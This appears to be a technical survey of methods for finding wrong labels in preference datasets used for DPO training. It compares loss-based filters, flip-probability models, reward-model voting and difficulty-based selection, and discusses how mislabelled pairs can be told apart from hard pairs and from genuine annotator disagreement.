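At 5 per cent noise there are 19 correct pairs for every flipped one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 4.4 per cent for at least half of the flags to be right. Dropping the flagged pairs would still reduce the share of wrong labels to 1 per cent, but reversing their labels would more than double the number of wrong labels, from 50 to 116 per 1,000 pairs.

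In practice the two rates would change. A developer who expects little noise can flag fewer pairs. Under the bell-curve assumption, 28 of the 50 pairs in the top 5 per cent would be flips, which doubles the precision but misses 22 flips instead of 8. The model also learns the right rankings more firmly when fewer labels are wrong, which widens the gap in loss between flips and ordinary pairs. But hard pairs and close pairs don't become rarer when the noise falls, so they make up a larger share of the high-loss list.

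PLC-DPO also gives the "flipped" state more weight than the share of labels deliberately flipped. After researchers flipped 5 per cent of UltraFeedback's labels, that state received 26.5 per cent of the total weight. Errors already in the dataset may account for part of the gap. On 8,000 held-out pairs with no planted flips, an independent reward model scored the response labelled worse above the other in 22.9 per cent of pairs, and PLC-DPO's "flipped" weight predicted which pairs these were with an AUROC of 0.779.

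Hardly any of the 26.5 per cent went to the planted flips, however. They received an average "flipped" weight of 0.074, against 0.275 for the untouched pairs, so they accounted for little more than 1 per cent of the total. In this test the researchers had placed the flips on what *PLC-DPO* calls hard pairs, and the method ranked those flips worse than a coin would have done until the noise rate was high:

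| Share of pairs flipped | "Flipped" weight on flips | "Flipped" weight on the rest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.275 | 0.293 |
| 10% | 0.179 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| 20% | 0.401 | 0.421 | 0.493 |
| 30% | 0.554 | 0.434 | 0.592 |

This makes sense if hard pairs are those where the policy tends to prefer the wrong response. A policy that favours tidy code prefers the wrong response in the median-function pair, so reversing the label makes it agree with the policy. The loss then falls, and the wrong label looks clean. At 20 per cent noise, the AUROC was 0.731 for random flips and 0.493 for flips on hard pairs, so a detection figure means little unless you know which pairs the researchers flipped.

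### Errors that were there before

Planted flips also make detectors look worse than they are when a dataset already contains wrong labels. Suppose 250 labels in a set of 1,000 are wrong, roughly the share that researchers have found in HH-RLHF using some reward models, and 200 labels are then reversed at random. About 50 of the reversals correct an existing error and 150 create a new one, which leaves 350 wrong labels, 200 of them old errors. A perfect detector would flag exactly those 350 and so catch only 150 of the 200 planted flips. Researchers who counted only the planted flips as errors would record a recall of 75 per cent, a precision of 43 per cent and an AUROC of 0.75.

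PLC-DPO's 0.731 may therefore be close to the best possible score or well short of it, depending on how many of UltraFeedback's original labels are wrong. A perfect detector would score 0.77 if all the labels that the independent reward model's scores contradicted (22.9 per cent) were wrong, and 0.94 if only those that Cleanlab flagged (6 per cent) were wrong.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Randomly flipped labels are the easiest wrong labels to find, because nothing about a pair predicts whether its label was flipped, so a model can fit the wrong label only by memorising the pair. When many wrong labels share a feature, the model can learn to predict them from that feature instead.

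Take 1,000 pairs, of which 800 are ordinary and have 10 per cent random flips. In the other 200 the better response is much longer, and hurried annotators marked the shorter one as better 80 per cent of the time. A model that recognises the two kinds of pair, but has memorised none of them, learns to predict each kind's labels at the rate at which they occur:

| Pairs | Number | Loss |
|---|---|---|
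| Ordinary, correct | 720 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, flipped at random | 80 | 2.30 |
| Longer response better, wrong label | 160 | 0.22 |
| Longer response better, correct label | 40 | 1.61 |

Dropping every pair whose label differs from the model's prediction removes all 80 random flips but none of the 160 systematic errors. It also removes the 40 correct labels that were the only evidence against the annotators' habit. The systematic errors have a slightly higher loss than ordinary correct pairs (0.22 versus 0.11), but real losses vary by far more than that.

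Loss fluctuation doesn't reveal systematic labelling errors either, since the model's preferences match the wrong labels and a low loss fluctuates little. The gradients of these mislabelled pairs reinforce one another, so they don't appear to oppose the gradients of the rest of the data. *PLC-DPO* acknowledges a related weakness in its margin, which may mislead when the policy and its reference model share systematic errors.

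Cho and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF by flipping labels according to length so that the data favoured shorter responses. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each policy ranked correctly.

| Share flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 51.7 | 62.1 |
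| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 |

Dr. DPO beat plain DPO at every rate of random flips. With length-based flips, it was far ahead at 10 per cent, but from 20 per cent on it fell below plain DPO and did worse than guessing. Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs with a low loss, which helps while those pairs are correct. Once the policy has learned to prefer short answers, the correct pairs in which a long answer won have a high loss, and Dr. DPO reduces their influence. GAPO, whose weight doesn't depend directly on the margin, did better than both up to 30 per cent flips. DPO scored lower at 10 per cent than at 20, which suggests that differences of two or three points may be chance.

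### Modelling the pattern

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to learn which pairs are likely to have wrong labels. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), gives every pair its own flip probability $\epsilon_x$. If $p=\sigma(m)$ is the policy's probability for the recorded label, the probability of observing that label after a possible flip is

$$\tilde p = (1-\epsilon_x)\,p + \epsilon_x\,(1-p)$$

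The policy trains on the loss $-\log\tilde p$. For the flipped spider pair with a margin of −2, the push towards "six" is 0.88 if $\epsilon_x$ is 0, as in DPO. It is 0.23 if $\epsilon_x$ is 0.2 and zero if $\epsilon_x$ is 0.5. If $\epsilon_x$ is 0.8, the push is 0.09 towards "eight" instead. RE-PO makes the same correction for a given error rate, but it estimates that rate from who labelled the pair, while FA-DPO estimates it from the pair's features.

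A logistic regression computes $\epsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their DPO rewards. Its features are the average and the absolute difference of each quantity across the two responses. Swapping the responses changes none of these features, so they don't reveal which response the annotator chose. Training first fits the regression using what the policy has learned early on, then alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy.

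Xu and colleagues used another logistic model to create errors that follow a pattern. They started it with random parameters, adjusted it until it gave the intended share of pairs a flip probability above 0.8, and then flipped the labels of those pairs. The table shows how a small policy trained on these labels ranked clean test pairs from HH Golden, a version of HH-RLHF whose chosen responses are better.

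| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| ROPO | 98.8 | 93.3 | 82.9 | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| rDPO | 96.8 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

A policy that fully learned the pattern would get every pair of the affected kind wrong, so its accuracy would be 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent at the four noise rates. At noise rates of 20 per cent and above, DPO's accuracy was within four points of these figures. The policy had evidently learned the errors as a rule and applied that rule to new pairs, so most of the flipped training pairs would have had a low loss. ROPO, which filters by loss and limits the influence of pairs whose labels contradict the policy, did no better than DPO until the noise rate reached 40 per cent.

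FA-DPO lost almost nothing, and its predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the true ones. The test suited the method because it used one logistic model to generate the flips and another to detect them. Xu and colleagues restricted the second model to length features to make the task harder, but average length predicted most of the variation. Human errors may depend on features missing from the model.

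The gains were smaller on UltraFeedback's original labels. FA-DPO ranked 73.1 per cent of test pairs correctly, against 68.2 per cent for DPO and 70.8 per cent for ROPO, but its win rate was within a fifth of a point of DPO's. When labels were deliberately flipped, FA-DPO's lead in ranking accuracy over the next-best method grew from 1.3 points at 10 per cent noise to 16.7 points at 40 per cent.

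The order of training greatly affects accuracy. When Xu and colleagues left out the initial fitting stage on HH Golden with 20 per cent flips, accuracy fell from 97–99 per cent to 77–85 per cent, about the same as DPO. Their convergence proof for the flip model also assumes that the policy already has the right preferences. FA-DPO seems to work by intervening after the policy has learned the general preference but before it learns the exceptions. If annotators' errors are as easy to learn as their real preferences, that interval may not exist.

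### Why the labels alone are not enough

Wrong labels are hard to find partly because different error rates can produce the same share of labels for each response. Suppose that 62 per cent of labels on a certain kind of pair favour the first response. It could be that 62 per cent of people prefer it and no labels are wrong, that 70 per cent prefer it and 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, or that everyone prefers it and 38 per cent are wrong. In FA-DPO's formula, all three give a $\tilde p$ of 0.62, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. To choose between the explanations, a method needs an assumption about people's preferences or some trusted labels.

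In October 2026, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, made the same point about feedback on single responses, such as likes. They write that error rates for individual examples are "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone". Their formula has two error rates, $\mu$ for a good response that gets a bad mark and $\nu$ for a bad response that gets a good one:

$$P(r=1\mid x) = (1-\mu-\nu)\,P(r^*=1\mid x) + \nu$$

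Here $x$ is a prompt with its response, $r$ is the recorded mark, and $r^*$ is the true mark. The data determine only the left-hand side, which leaves three unknowns on the right.

Pan and colleagues use a small set of clean marks to estimate the error rates $\mu$ and $\nu$. A network estimates both rates for each response, and the recorded mark $r$ is then converted into an estimate of the true one, $(r-\nu)/(1-\mu-\nu)$. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\nu=0.3$, a like becomes 1.17 and a dislike becomes −0.5. A good response receives 90 per cent likes at these rates, so its estimates average exactly 1. Training adjusts the network until the noisy examples, with their estimated marks, resemble the clean examples as closely as possible in both meaning and mark. The reward model then trains on a loss corrected with the estimated rates, which Pan and colleagues prove is correct on average if those rates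 are correct. The clean examples therefore have to cover the kinds of response on which annotators make mistakes.

PerpCorrect (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) first trains a separate language model on a small set of pairs with trusted labels. It then uses that model to compare the perplexity of the two responses in each pair, which measures how unexpected the text is. If the chosen response has much higher perplexity than the rejected one, PerpCorrect treats this as a sign that the label is flipped. It adds the clearest cases from the noisy data to the model's training set, reversing those that look flipped, and then uses the improved model to correct the whole dataset.

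The logarithm of perplexity is the negative of the average log-probability per token, so this difference is close to a SimPO margin with its sign reversed. PerpCorrect's advantage over ordinary loss screening therefore comes mainly from training its model on trusted pairs first. Confirmation bias can return once the model starts training on pairs it has selected. The trusted pairs give it a better starting point, but they help only against errors that they don't also contain.

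### Judging a filter by the policy it produces

On real data without planted flips, researchers usually judge a filter by training a policy on the pairs it keeps. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods this way on four datasets, using DPO and the open model Llama3-8B. They acknowledge that such a test can't measure recall or false positives, because nobody knows which labels are wrong.

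The method closest to loss screening trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and flags the pairs with the lowest average margin. Another uses six public reward models, trained on other data, and flags a pair if more than half of them score the rejected response higher. A third does not use the labels and keeps only the 6,000 prompts that an AI model gave the most topic and task tags. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to each policy's responses.

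| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Own models, drop | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Own models, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Outside models, drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Outside models, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Dropping the pairs that the dataset's own models contradicted helped a little on three datasets and hurt on UltraFeedback. Yeh and Li tried dropping 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent and report the best outcome, so even these results overstate the benefit. On UltraFeedback the score fell steadily from 3.99 at 10 per cent to 3.73 at 40 per cent, as one would expect if few of its labels are wrong and most flags are false alarms.

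Voting by six outside reward models worked better on all four datasets when the developer dropped the flagged pairs. These models hadn't been trained on the labels they were checking, so errors peculiar to one dataset's annotators were less likely to affect their votes. But the model that scored the policies was also a public reward model, and it may share some of the six models' biases.

The filter that ignores the labels beat the dataset's own models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. A better policy is therefore poor evidence that a filter found wrong labels, because choosing better prompts can also improve the policy. Yeh and Li saw this when they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the outside models had flagged and 50 that those models had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data.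 Both responses to these prompts tended to be generic or made up. Some of the flagged labels were correct.

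## Are hard pairs wrong, or only hard?

A correctly labelled pair can still have a high loss, as in the example of the tidy but faulty median function. Some researchers remove such pairs because training on them makes the policy worse, and others keep them because the model can learn things from them that it doesn't learn from easy pairs. They disagree partly because some use "hard" for pairs that a model gets wrong, and others use it for pairs whose responses are close in quality.

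### Removing what the model can't learn

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that very hard pairs damage a policy even when their labels are correct. Their first measure of difficulty is the learned step, the training step after which a pair's DPO margin stays above 0.4. They compute it only for pairs outside the training data, so the policy can't have memorised them. Four models, each trained on ten different subsets of UltraFeedback, learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. This shows that difficulty is consistent across runs, but hard pairs could still be mislabelled, because a wrong label would be present in every run.

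Finding the learned step means testing the model after every update, so they use a cheaper substitute called validation loss:

1. They split the dataset at random into two halves and train a DPO model on each.
2. Each model computes its loss on the half it has not seen.
3. They repeat this with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.

Validation loss correlated with the learned step at 0.92 to 0.93. Selective DPO trains a new policy on the pairs with the lowest validation loss, in order from easy to hard. For UltraFeedback, it keeps half of the data. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without the adjustment for length.

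| Method | Mistral-7B, adjusted | Mistral-7B, unadjusted | Llama-3-8B, adjusted | Llama-3-8B, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| DPO with suspect labels reversed | 15.4 | 13.1 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 25.3 |

Leaving out the hard half raised the unadjusted win rate by 16.4 and 9.8 points, and the adjusted win rate by 12.0 and 6.7 points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. Training order mattered little, since shuffling the selected pairs worked about as well.

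The filter also removed useful pairs. On GSM8K's school math problems, the Mistral policy scored 30.4 per cent after DPO and 14.5 per cent after Selective DPO. Keeping 60 per cent of the pairs instead of 50 raised the score to 28.6 per cent. Gao and colleagues explain that math pairs tend to be hard, and that the policy often gave a correct answer in the wrong format. CRM's lower scores on hard and safety categories raise the same concern about filtering by loss.

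### Were the removed labels wrong?

Gao and colleagues tested whether hard pairs are mislabelled by reversing the labels of the hardest 40 per cent in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a set of about 7,000 pairs. The policy still got worse when training reached those pairs, so they conclude that wrong labels aren't the main cause. But the test only rules out that most of the hard labels are wrong, because if 30 per cent were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70 per cent wrong.

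They also chose a dataset known for its high quality. Hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which they note contains mislabelled pairs, so label errors may explain part of the damage there. The second row of the first table gives better evidence on UltraFeedback, because it shows the effect of reversing only the labels that a separate reward model, ArmoRM, disagrees with. Reversing them added less than a point to any win rate, although this test would miss wrong labels that ArmoRM agrees with.

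The most persuasive evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the Argilla pairs, ordered from easy to hard. The win rate peaked after the easiest 64 per cent of pairs for the 3-billion model, 71 per cent for the 7-billion model and 81 per cent for the 14-billion model. A wrong label is wrong for every model, so if labelling errors alone caused the win rate to fall after the peak, all three models should peak at about the same point. About 1,200 pairs that lowered the smallest model's win rate seem to have helped the largest.

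The peaks come from curves fitted to scattered results, so their exact positions are uncertain. A larger model may memorise wrong labels with less damage to its other judgements, which would also move the peak. The hardest 19 per cent of pairs harmed even the largest model, either because they were too hard for it or because their labels were wrong.

The printed examples suggest that both explanations are true at different levels of loss. Around the 60th percentile of validation loss, the labels are correct and the tasks are hard, such as adding two long numbers or translating from Japanese into Filipino. Of the three pairs with the highest loss, Gao and colleagues consider two mislabelled. In one, the user asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a passage, and offers three options. The rejected response is "Yes", while the chosen response is about passports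 and never picks an option.

The rejected responses in the three easiest pairs all have a similar gushing, childlike voice. A policy that learns from such pairs to reject this voice will strongly contradict the World Cup label, just as it would contradict a flipped label. However, three pairs per level are far too few to estimate an error rate.

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) did the opposite of Selective DPO and trained only on the hardest tenth of each dataset. They ranked the pairs by their DPO margin under a separate, already preference-trained model, counting the lowest margins as the hardest. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

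| Dataset | Hardest tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the hardest tenth of pairs beat training on a random tenth on all four datasets. Each lead is only about a point, which could be chance on a benchmark of 805 prompts, but there is no sign that the hard pairs were harmful. Qi and colleagues justify choosing hard pairs by arguing that a model learns most from pairs with a margin near zero. Yet their ranking puts the most negative margins first, and a loss filter would discard those pairs as probable errors.

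This result is difficult to reconcile with that of Selective DPO. One difference is that the pairs were hard for the model that ranked them, but not necessarily for the policy trained on them. Selective DPO scored lower in this comparison, but it kept only the easiest 10 per cent of pairs, and Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping too few pairs hurts performance.

### Keeping close pairs by training on them differently

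In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue against discarding hard pairs. They measure difficulty by the gap between the ratings an AI model gave the two responses when the dataset was built. Pairs with a small gap count as hard, so their hard pairs are what this report calls ambiguous. The measure can't reveal a flipped label, because the higher-rated response is always the chosen one.

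Pang and colleagues drew 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three levels of difficulty and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. Win rates were highest for the policy trained on the pairs with the widest gaps, and fell as the gaps narrowed. The loss also fell more slowly on close pairs, and the margins were smaller. They therefore agree with the advocates of removal that hard pairs are poor training data for DPO.

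Their explanation is likelihood displacement, in which training makes both responses less probable. The DPO loss depends only on how probable the two responses are relative to each other, so it falls even if the chosen response becomes half as likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by more than half. Pang and colleagues argue that this happens especially when the responses are similar, because small differences between them give an unstable gradient.

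Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the easier pairs, in order of decreasing gap. It then trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses in the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, ignoring the rejected ones. A wrong label does little harm if the two responses really are close, since either boiled-egg recipe is worth imitating. It would do harm if the ratings were wrong and the chosen response said that a spider has six legs.

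| Method, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |

Of the three methods, MixDPO scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 and lowest on Arena-Hard. In this replication, Selective DPO's advantage over DPO disappeared in the length-adjusted scores.

To isolate the effect of the hard pairs, Pang and colleagues compared stopping after the DPO stage with continuing DPO on the hard pairs and with imitating those pairs' chosen responses. Imitation gave the highest length-adjusted win rate and lowered the unadjusted one only slightly. But they say this stage counteracts the policy's tendency to write too much, so imitating any good responses might have helped. A run that imitated 7,387 easy chosen responses would have shown whether the gain depended on using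 hard pairs.

The closest test to such a run swapped the hardest tenth of the data with the next hardest, so that DPO trained on the hardest pairs and imitation used the next hardest. The adjusted win rate fell to 8.7, slightly below DPO's. This suggests that which pairs get which treatment matters, but the swap changed both stages at once. Imitation also helped only in small amounts. When it covered half of the dataset, the win rate dropped to 3.8, about where the model had started.

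The two papers are probably mostly about different pairs. Gao and colleagues compared the gaps in GPT-4's ratings for pairs with low, medium and high validation loss, and the three distributions overlapped heavily. Pang and colleagues do report a clear correlation between rating gap and validation loss, but they describe it as positive, which would make the pairs with the widest gaps the hardest to learn.

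### When a reward model and the policy disagree

In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) look for pairs the policy can still learn from. They compare the margin $m_r$ given by an outside reward model, which also supplied the labels, with the policy's own margin $m_\pi$. The obvious measure is the difference, $m_r - m_\pi$, which is largest when the two models strongly disagree about which response is better.

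They found that this measure also picks out the reward model's mistakes. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy preferred the correct answer by 5.5. The difference of 11.7 was nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the measure rated a mislabelled pair as excellent training data. They therefore ignore the signs and use $|m_r| - |m_\pi|$, which they call alignment potential:

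| Policy's view of the pair | $m_r$ | $m_\pi$ | Difference | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees firmly | 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Undecided | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Contradicts firmly | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

GPT-4 re-judged the top tenth of pairs under each measure, and its judgements matched the labels notably more often for pairs chosen by alignment potential. Training on the top 40 per cent gave a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than training on a random 40 per cent, by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma.

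Alignment potential gives a low score to every pair on which the policy and the reward model disagree, whichever of them is wrong. If the policy firmly preferred the faulty median function, the correct label would score as low as a mistaken one. Selecting pairs on which the policy is undecided therefore avoids many labelling errors, but it also leaves out the pairs the policy most needs to learn from.

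### Variability across responses is not loss fluctuation

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts the layout of *Dataset Cartography* to scores of response quality. Each response to a prompt gets a score, for instance its similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. Quality on the map is the average of a prompt's scores, and variability is their variance. Unlike loss fluctuation, neither measure depends on training.

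For two responses, the variability is the variance of their scores, which equals the square of half the gap between them. If "eight" scores 0.9 and "six" scores 0.1, the variability is 0.16. For two equally good egg recipes, it is zero. High variability therefore marks a clear preference, whereas in *Dataset Cartography* it marks an example the model was undecided about.

Lee and colleagues put the most variable third of UltraFeedback prompts in one group and split the rest by quality. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3-8B.

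| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Close responses, low quality | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Close responses, high quality | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| Random third | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| All pairs | 18.2 | 17.5 |

Pairs with a clear preference gave the worst results in Lee and colleagues' study but the best in Pang and colleagues', which used the same dataset and base model. The results may conflict partly because the studies measured the gap differently. But Lee and colleagues also found that, under SimPO, training on a random half of the close pairs scored 8.6 per cent, much lower than training on the high-quality half. Close pairs helped when both responses were good, so a better policy doesn't necessarily mean cleaner labels, as in Yeh and Li's comparison.

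The map also offers a check on labels. Lee and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between a prompt's recorded ratings and its quality scores, and treat a low value as a warning. One flagged question, with a similarity of 0.67, asks who sang a certain song in a film. The correct answer, "LaVern Baker", was rated 2.75, while a response that named Cher and then added an unrelated question was rated 3.25.

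That looks like a real error, but swapping the two ratings, so that the correct answer is rated highest, raises the similarity only to 0.73. The similarity is low mainly because one response has a far higher quality score than the rest, while the ratings are all between 2.5 and 3.25. Comparing the order of the responses by score and by rating would be a more direct test.

### Three observations that separate hard from wrong

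A stronger model's loss on the same pair can help distinguish wrong pairs from hard ones. Gao and colleagues found that pairs that were hard for a larger model were usually hard for smaller ones too, but some pairs were hard only for the small models. Those pairs are probably correct but need a more capable model. Suppose a small model disagrees with 100 labels, of which 30 are wrong and 70 are correct labels on hard pairs. If a larger model disagrees with 27 of the wrong labels and half of the correct ones, then 35 of the 38 labels it agrees with are correct, but only 27 of the 62 it disagrees with are wrong. Its agreement is therefore better evidence that a label is correct than its disagreement is that a label is wrong. The stronger model should also be trained on different labels, or it may reproduce the same annotators' habits.

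A second label helps if it comes from a judge who can actually do the task. For the median function, running both versions on a list of even length shows which is correct. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes an approach that takes less work: it re-scores the responses in DPO datasets with a reward model and has a language model rate the difficulty of each prompt. If the reward model scores the rejected response higher, the label is more suspect when the prompt is easy, because on a hard prompt the reward model may be the one that is wrong. Two people may also disagree without either label being a mistake.

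The remaining observation is whether the pair's loss falls as the model learns related pairs. Suppose the median-function pair and the flipped spider pair both have a margin of −2. Training on other pairs that reward working code might raise the median-function pair's margin to −1, which lowers its loss from 2.13 to 1.31. Training on other pairs about animals might lower the spider pair's margin to −3, which raises its loss from 2.13 to 3.05. The pair being tested must stay out of training, as in Gao and colleagues' learned step.

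Zhang and colleagues use a version of this test in their work on influence scores. They take a pair's loss under the current model and subtract its loss under a model trained on validation pairs. A positive difference means that training on the validation pairs made the label easier to predict. On a small Qwen model, this difference had a 0.77 correlation with how closely the pair's gradient agreed with those of the validation pairs. The test can't detect errors that the validation labels share.

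None of these papers applied all three tests to pairs whose labels were known to be wrong. The hard pairs whose labels *PLC-DPO* deliberately flipped would suit such an experiment, because ranking by margin alone did worse than chance at finding them at low noise rates.

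## Can training signals tell a wrong label from genuine disagreement?

Suppose 60 per cent of careful readers think the man should keep quiet about his sister's fiancé, and 40 per cent think he should tell her. The pair's only label in the dataset favours "tell her". Now suppose instead that every reader would favour keeping quiet, but annotators click the wrong response 40 per cent of the time, and one did so here. A model trains on the pair in the same way in both cases. The annotator's reason for the choice doesn't enter the loss or the gradient, so no statistic computed from them can recover it.

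### What breaks the tie

More information about the annotators can separate wrong labels from genuine disagreement, but some kinds help more than others. The table is based on the assumption that mistakes are independent of each other.

| Observation | Split opinion, no mistakes | One opinion, 40% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded label favours "tell her" | 40% | 40% |
| Two annotators choose differently | 48% | 48% |
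| One annotator, asked twice, chooses differently | 0% | 48% |

Labels from several people aren't enough to tell a wrong label from genuine disagreement unless the developer also knows that mistakes are rare. If annotators shared one opinion and each mislabelled 5 per cent of pairs, two of them would disagree on only about 10 per cent, so frequent disagreement would point to split opinion or to responses of similar quality.

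Knowing who gave each label also helps. Someone who chose "tell her" and favours frank advice in other pairs probably meant it, while someone who also chose "six" for the spider probably wasn't paying attention. Asking the same person again is the most direct test, but someone who misunderstood the instructions will repeat the mistake. Most public preference datasets include none of this information.

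A model trained on many pairs like this one learns to favour discretion. The labels for "tell her" then have the higher loss, like those for the shorter responses in the earlier example, and their gradients oppose the majority's. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked the DPO margins of majority and minority preferences separately in two small language models. During training, the models became skewed towards the majority's preferences and learned the minority's poorly. A sincere minority label can therefore have a higher loss and an opposing gradient throughout training.

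### Why careful annotators disagree

Genuine disagreement is common in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets previously available only with aggregated labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counts a pair as divided if annotators chose different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had an annotator who significantly preferred it.

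They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table shows the seven most relevant here. A pair can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
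| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model describes itself as a server, and in the other it prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are sensible readings of the request.

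Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator error. But they inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and three of them who sorted the same pairs agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The last row may also include ordinary mistakes, since an annotator who preferred a response with a factual error may have missed the error.

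The first row complicates Min and colleagues' experiment, in which the planted errors all favoured longer responses. An annotator in MultiPref who picks the longer response may just want more detail, so a label that Min and colleagues' experiment counts as an error may be a genuine preference there.

Gradients can conflict even when a single annotator labels every pair carefully. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study image-generation models. An annotator who compares two images weighs their beauty, their detail and how well they match the prompt, but records only one overall winner. Liu, Li and colleagues prove that reducing several criteria to one label produces conflicting gradients.

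Suppose an annotator cares equally about beauty and about matching the prompt, and a model has one adjustable weight for each. In the first pair, the chosen image is 3 points more beautiful but matches the prompt 1 point less well, so the gradient of the margin is (3, −1). In the second pair, the chosen image is 1 point less beautiful but matches 3 points better, so the gradient is (−1, 3). Both choices follow from the annotator's standard, yet the cosine between the gradients is −0.6. If 90 per cent of the data resembles the first pair and the rest resembles the second, the average gradient is (2.6, −0.6), and its cosine with the second pair's gradient is −0.52. A method that looks for gradients opposed to the rest of the data would flag the second pair even though its label is correct.

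Liu and colleagues' method, Semi-DPO, first trains a model on pairs that pass a consensus filter, then uses that model to relabel the conflicting pairs, and repeats the process. They report that the trained image models match human preferences better, without new annotation. But when one image wins on every criterion, the pair doesn't show how much each criterion matters. If most of the pairs that pass the filter are like this, the new labels on the conflicting pairs reflect trade-offs that the model never learned from people.

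*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models. UltraFeedback rates each response on several criteria, and two responses can rank in opposite orders on different criteria. Any single label then discards information about the trade-off, even if the ratings are accurate.

### How reward models score divided pairs

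A reward model could still reveal disagreement if it gave the two responses in a divided pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap in scores predicted which pairs were divided. They tried two large public reward models and several of their own, including some trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority label. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, so the gap was if anything a little wider on divided pairs.

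This makes loss a poor guide to mistakes on such pairs. Suppose annotators are evenly split between a detailed answer and a short one, and a reward model that has learned to favour detail gives the detailed answer a margin of 2. The labels for the short answer then have a loss of 2.13, the same as the flipped spider pair.

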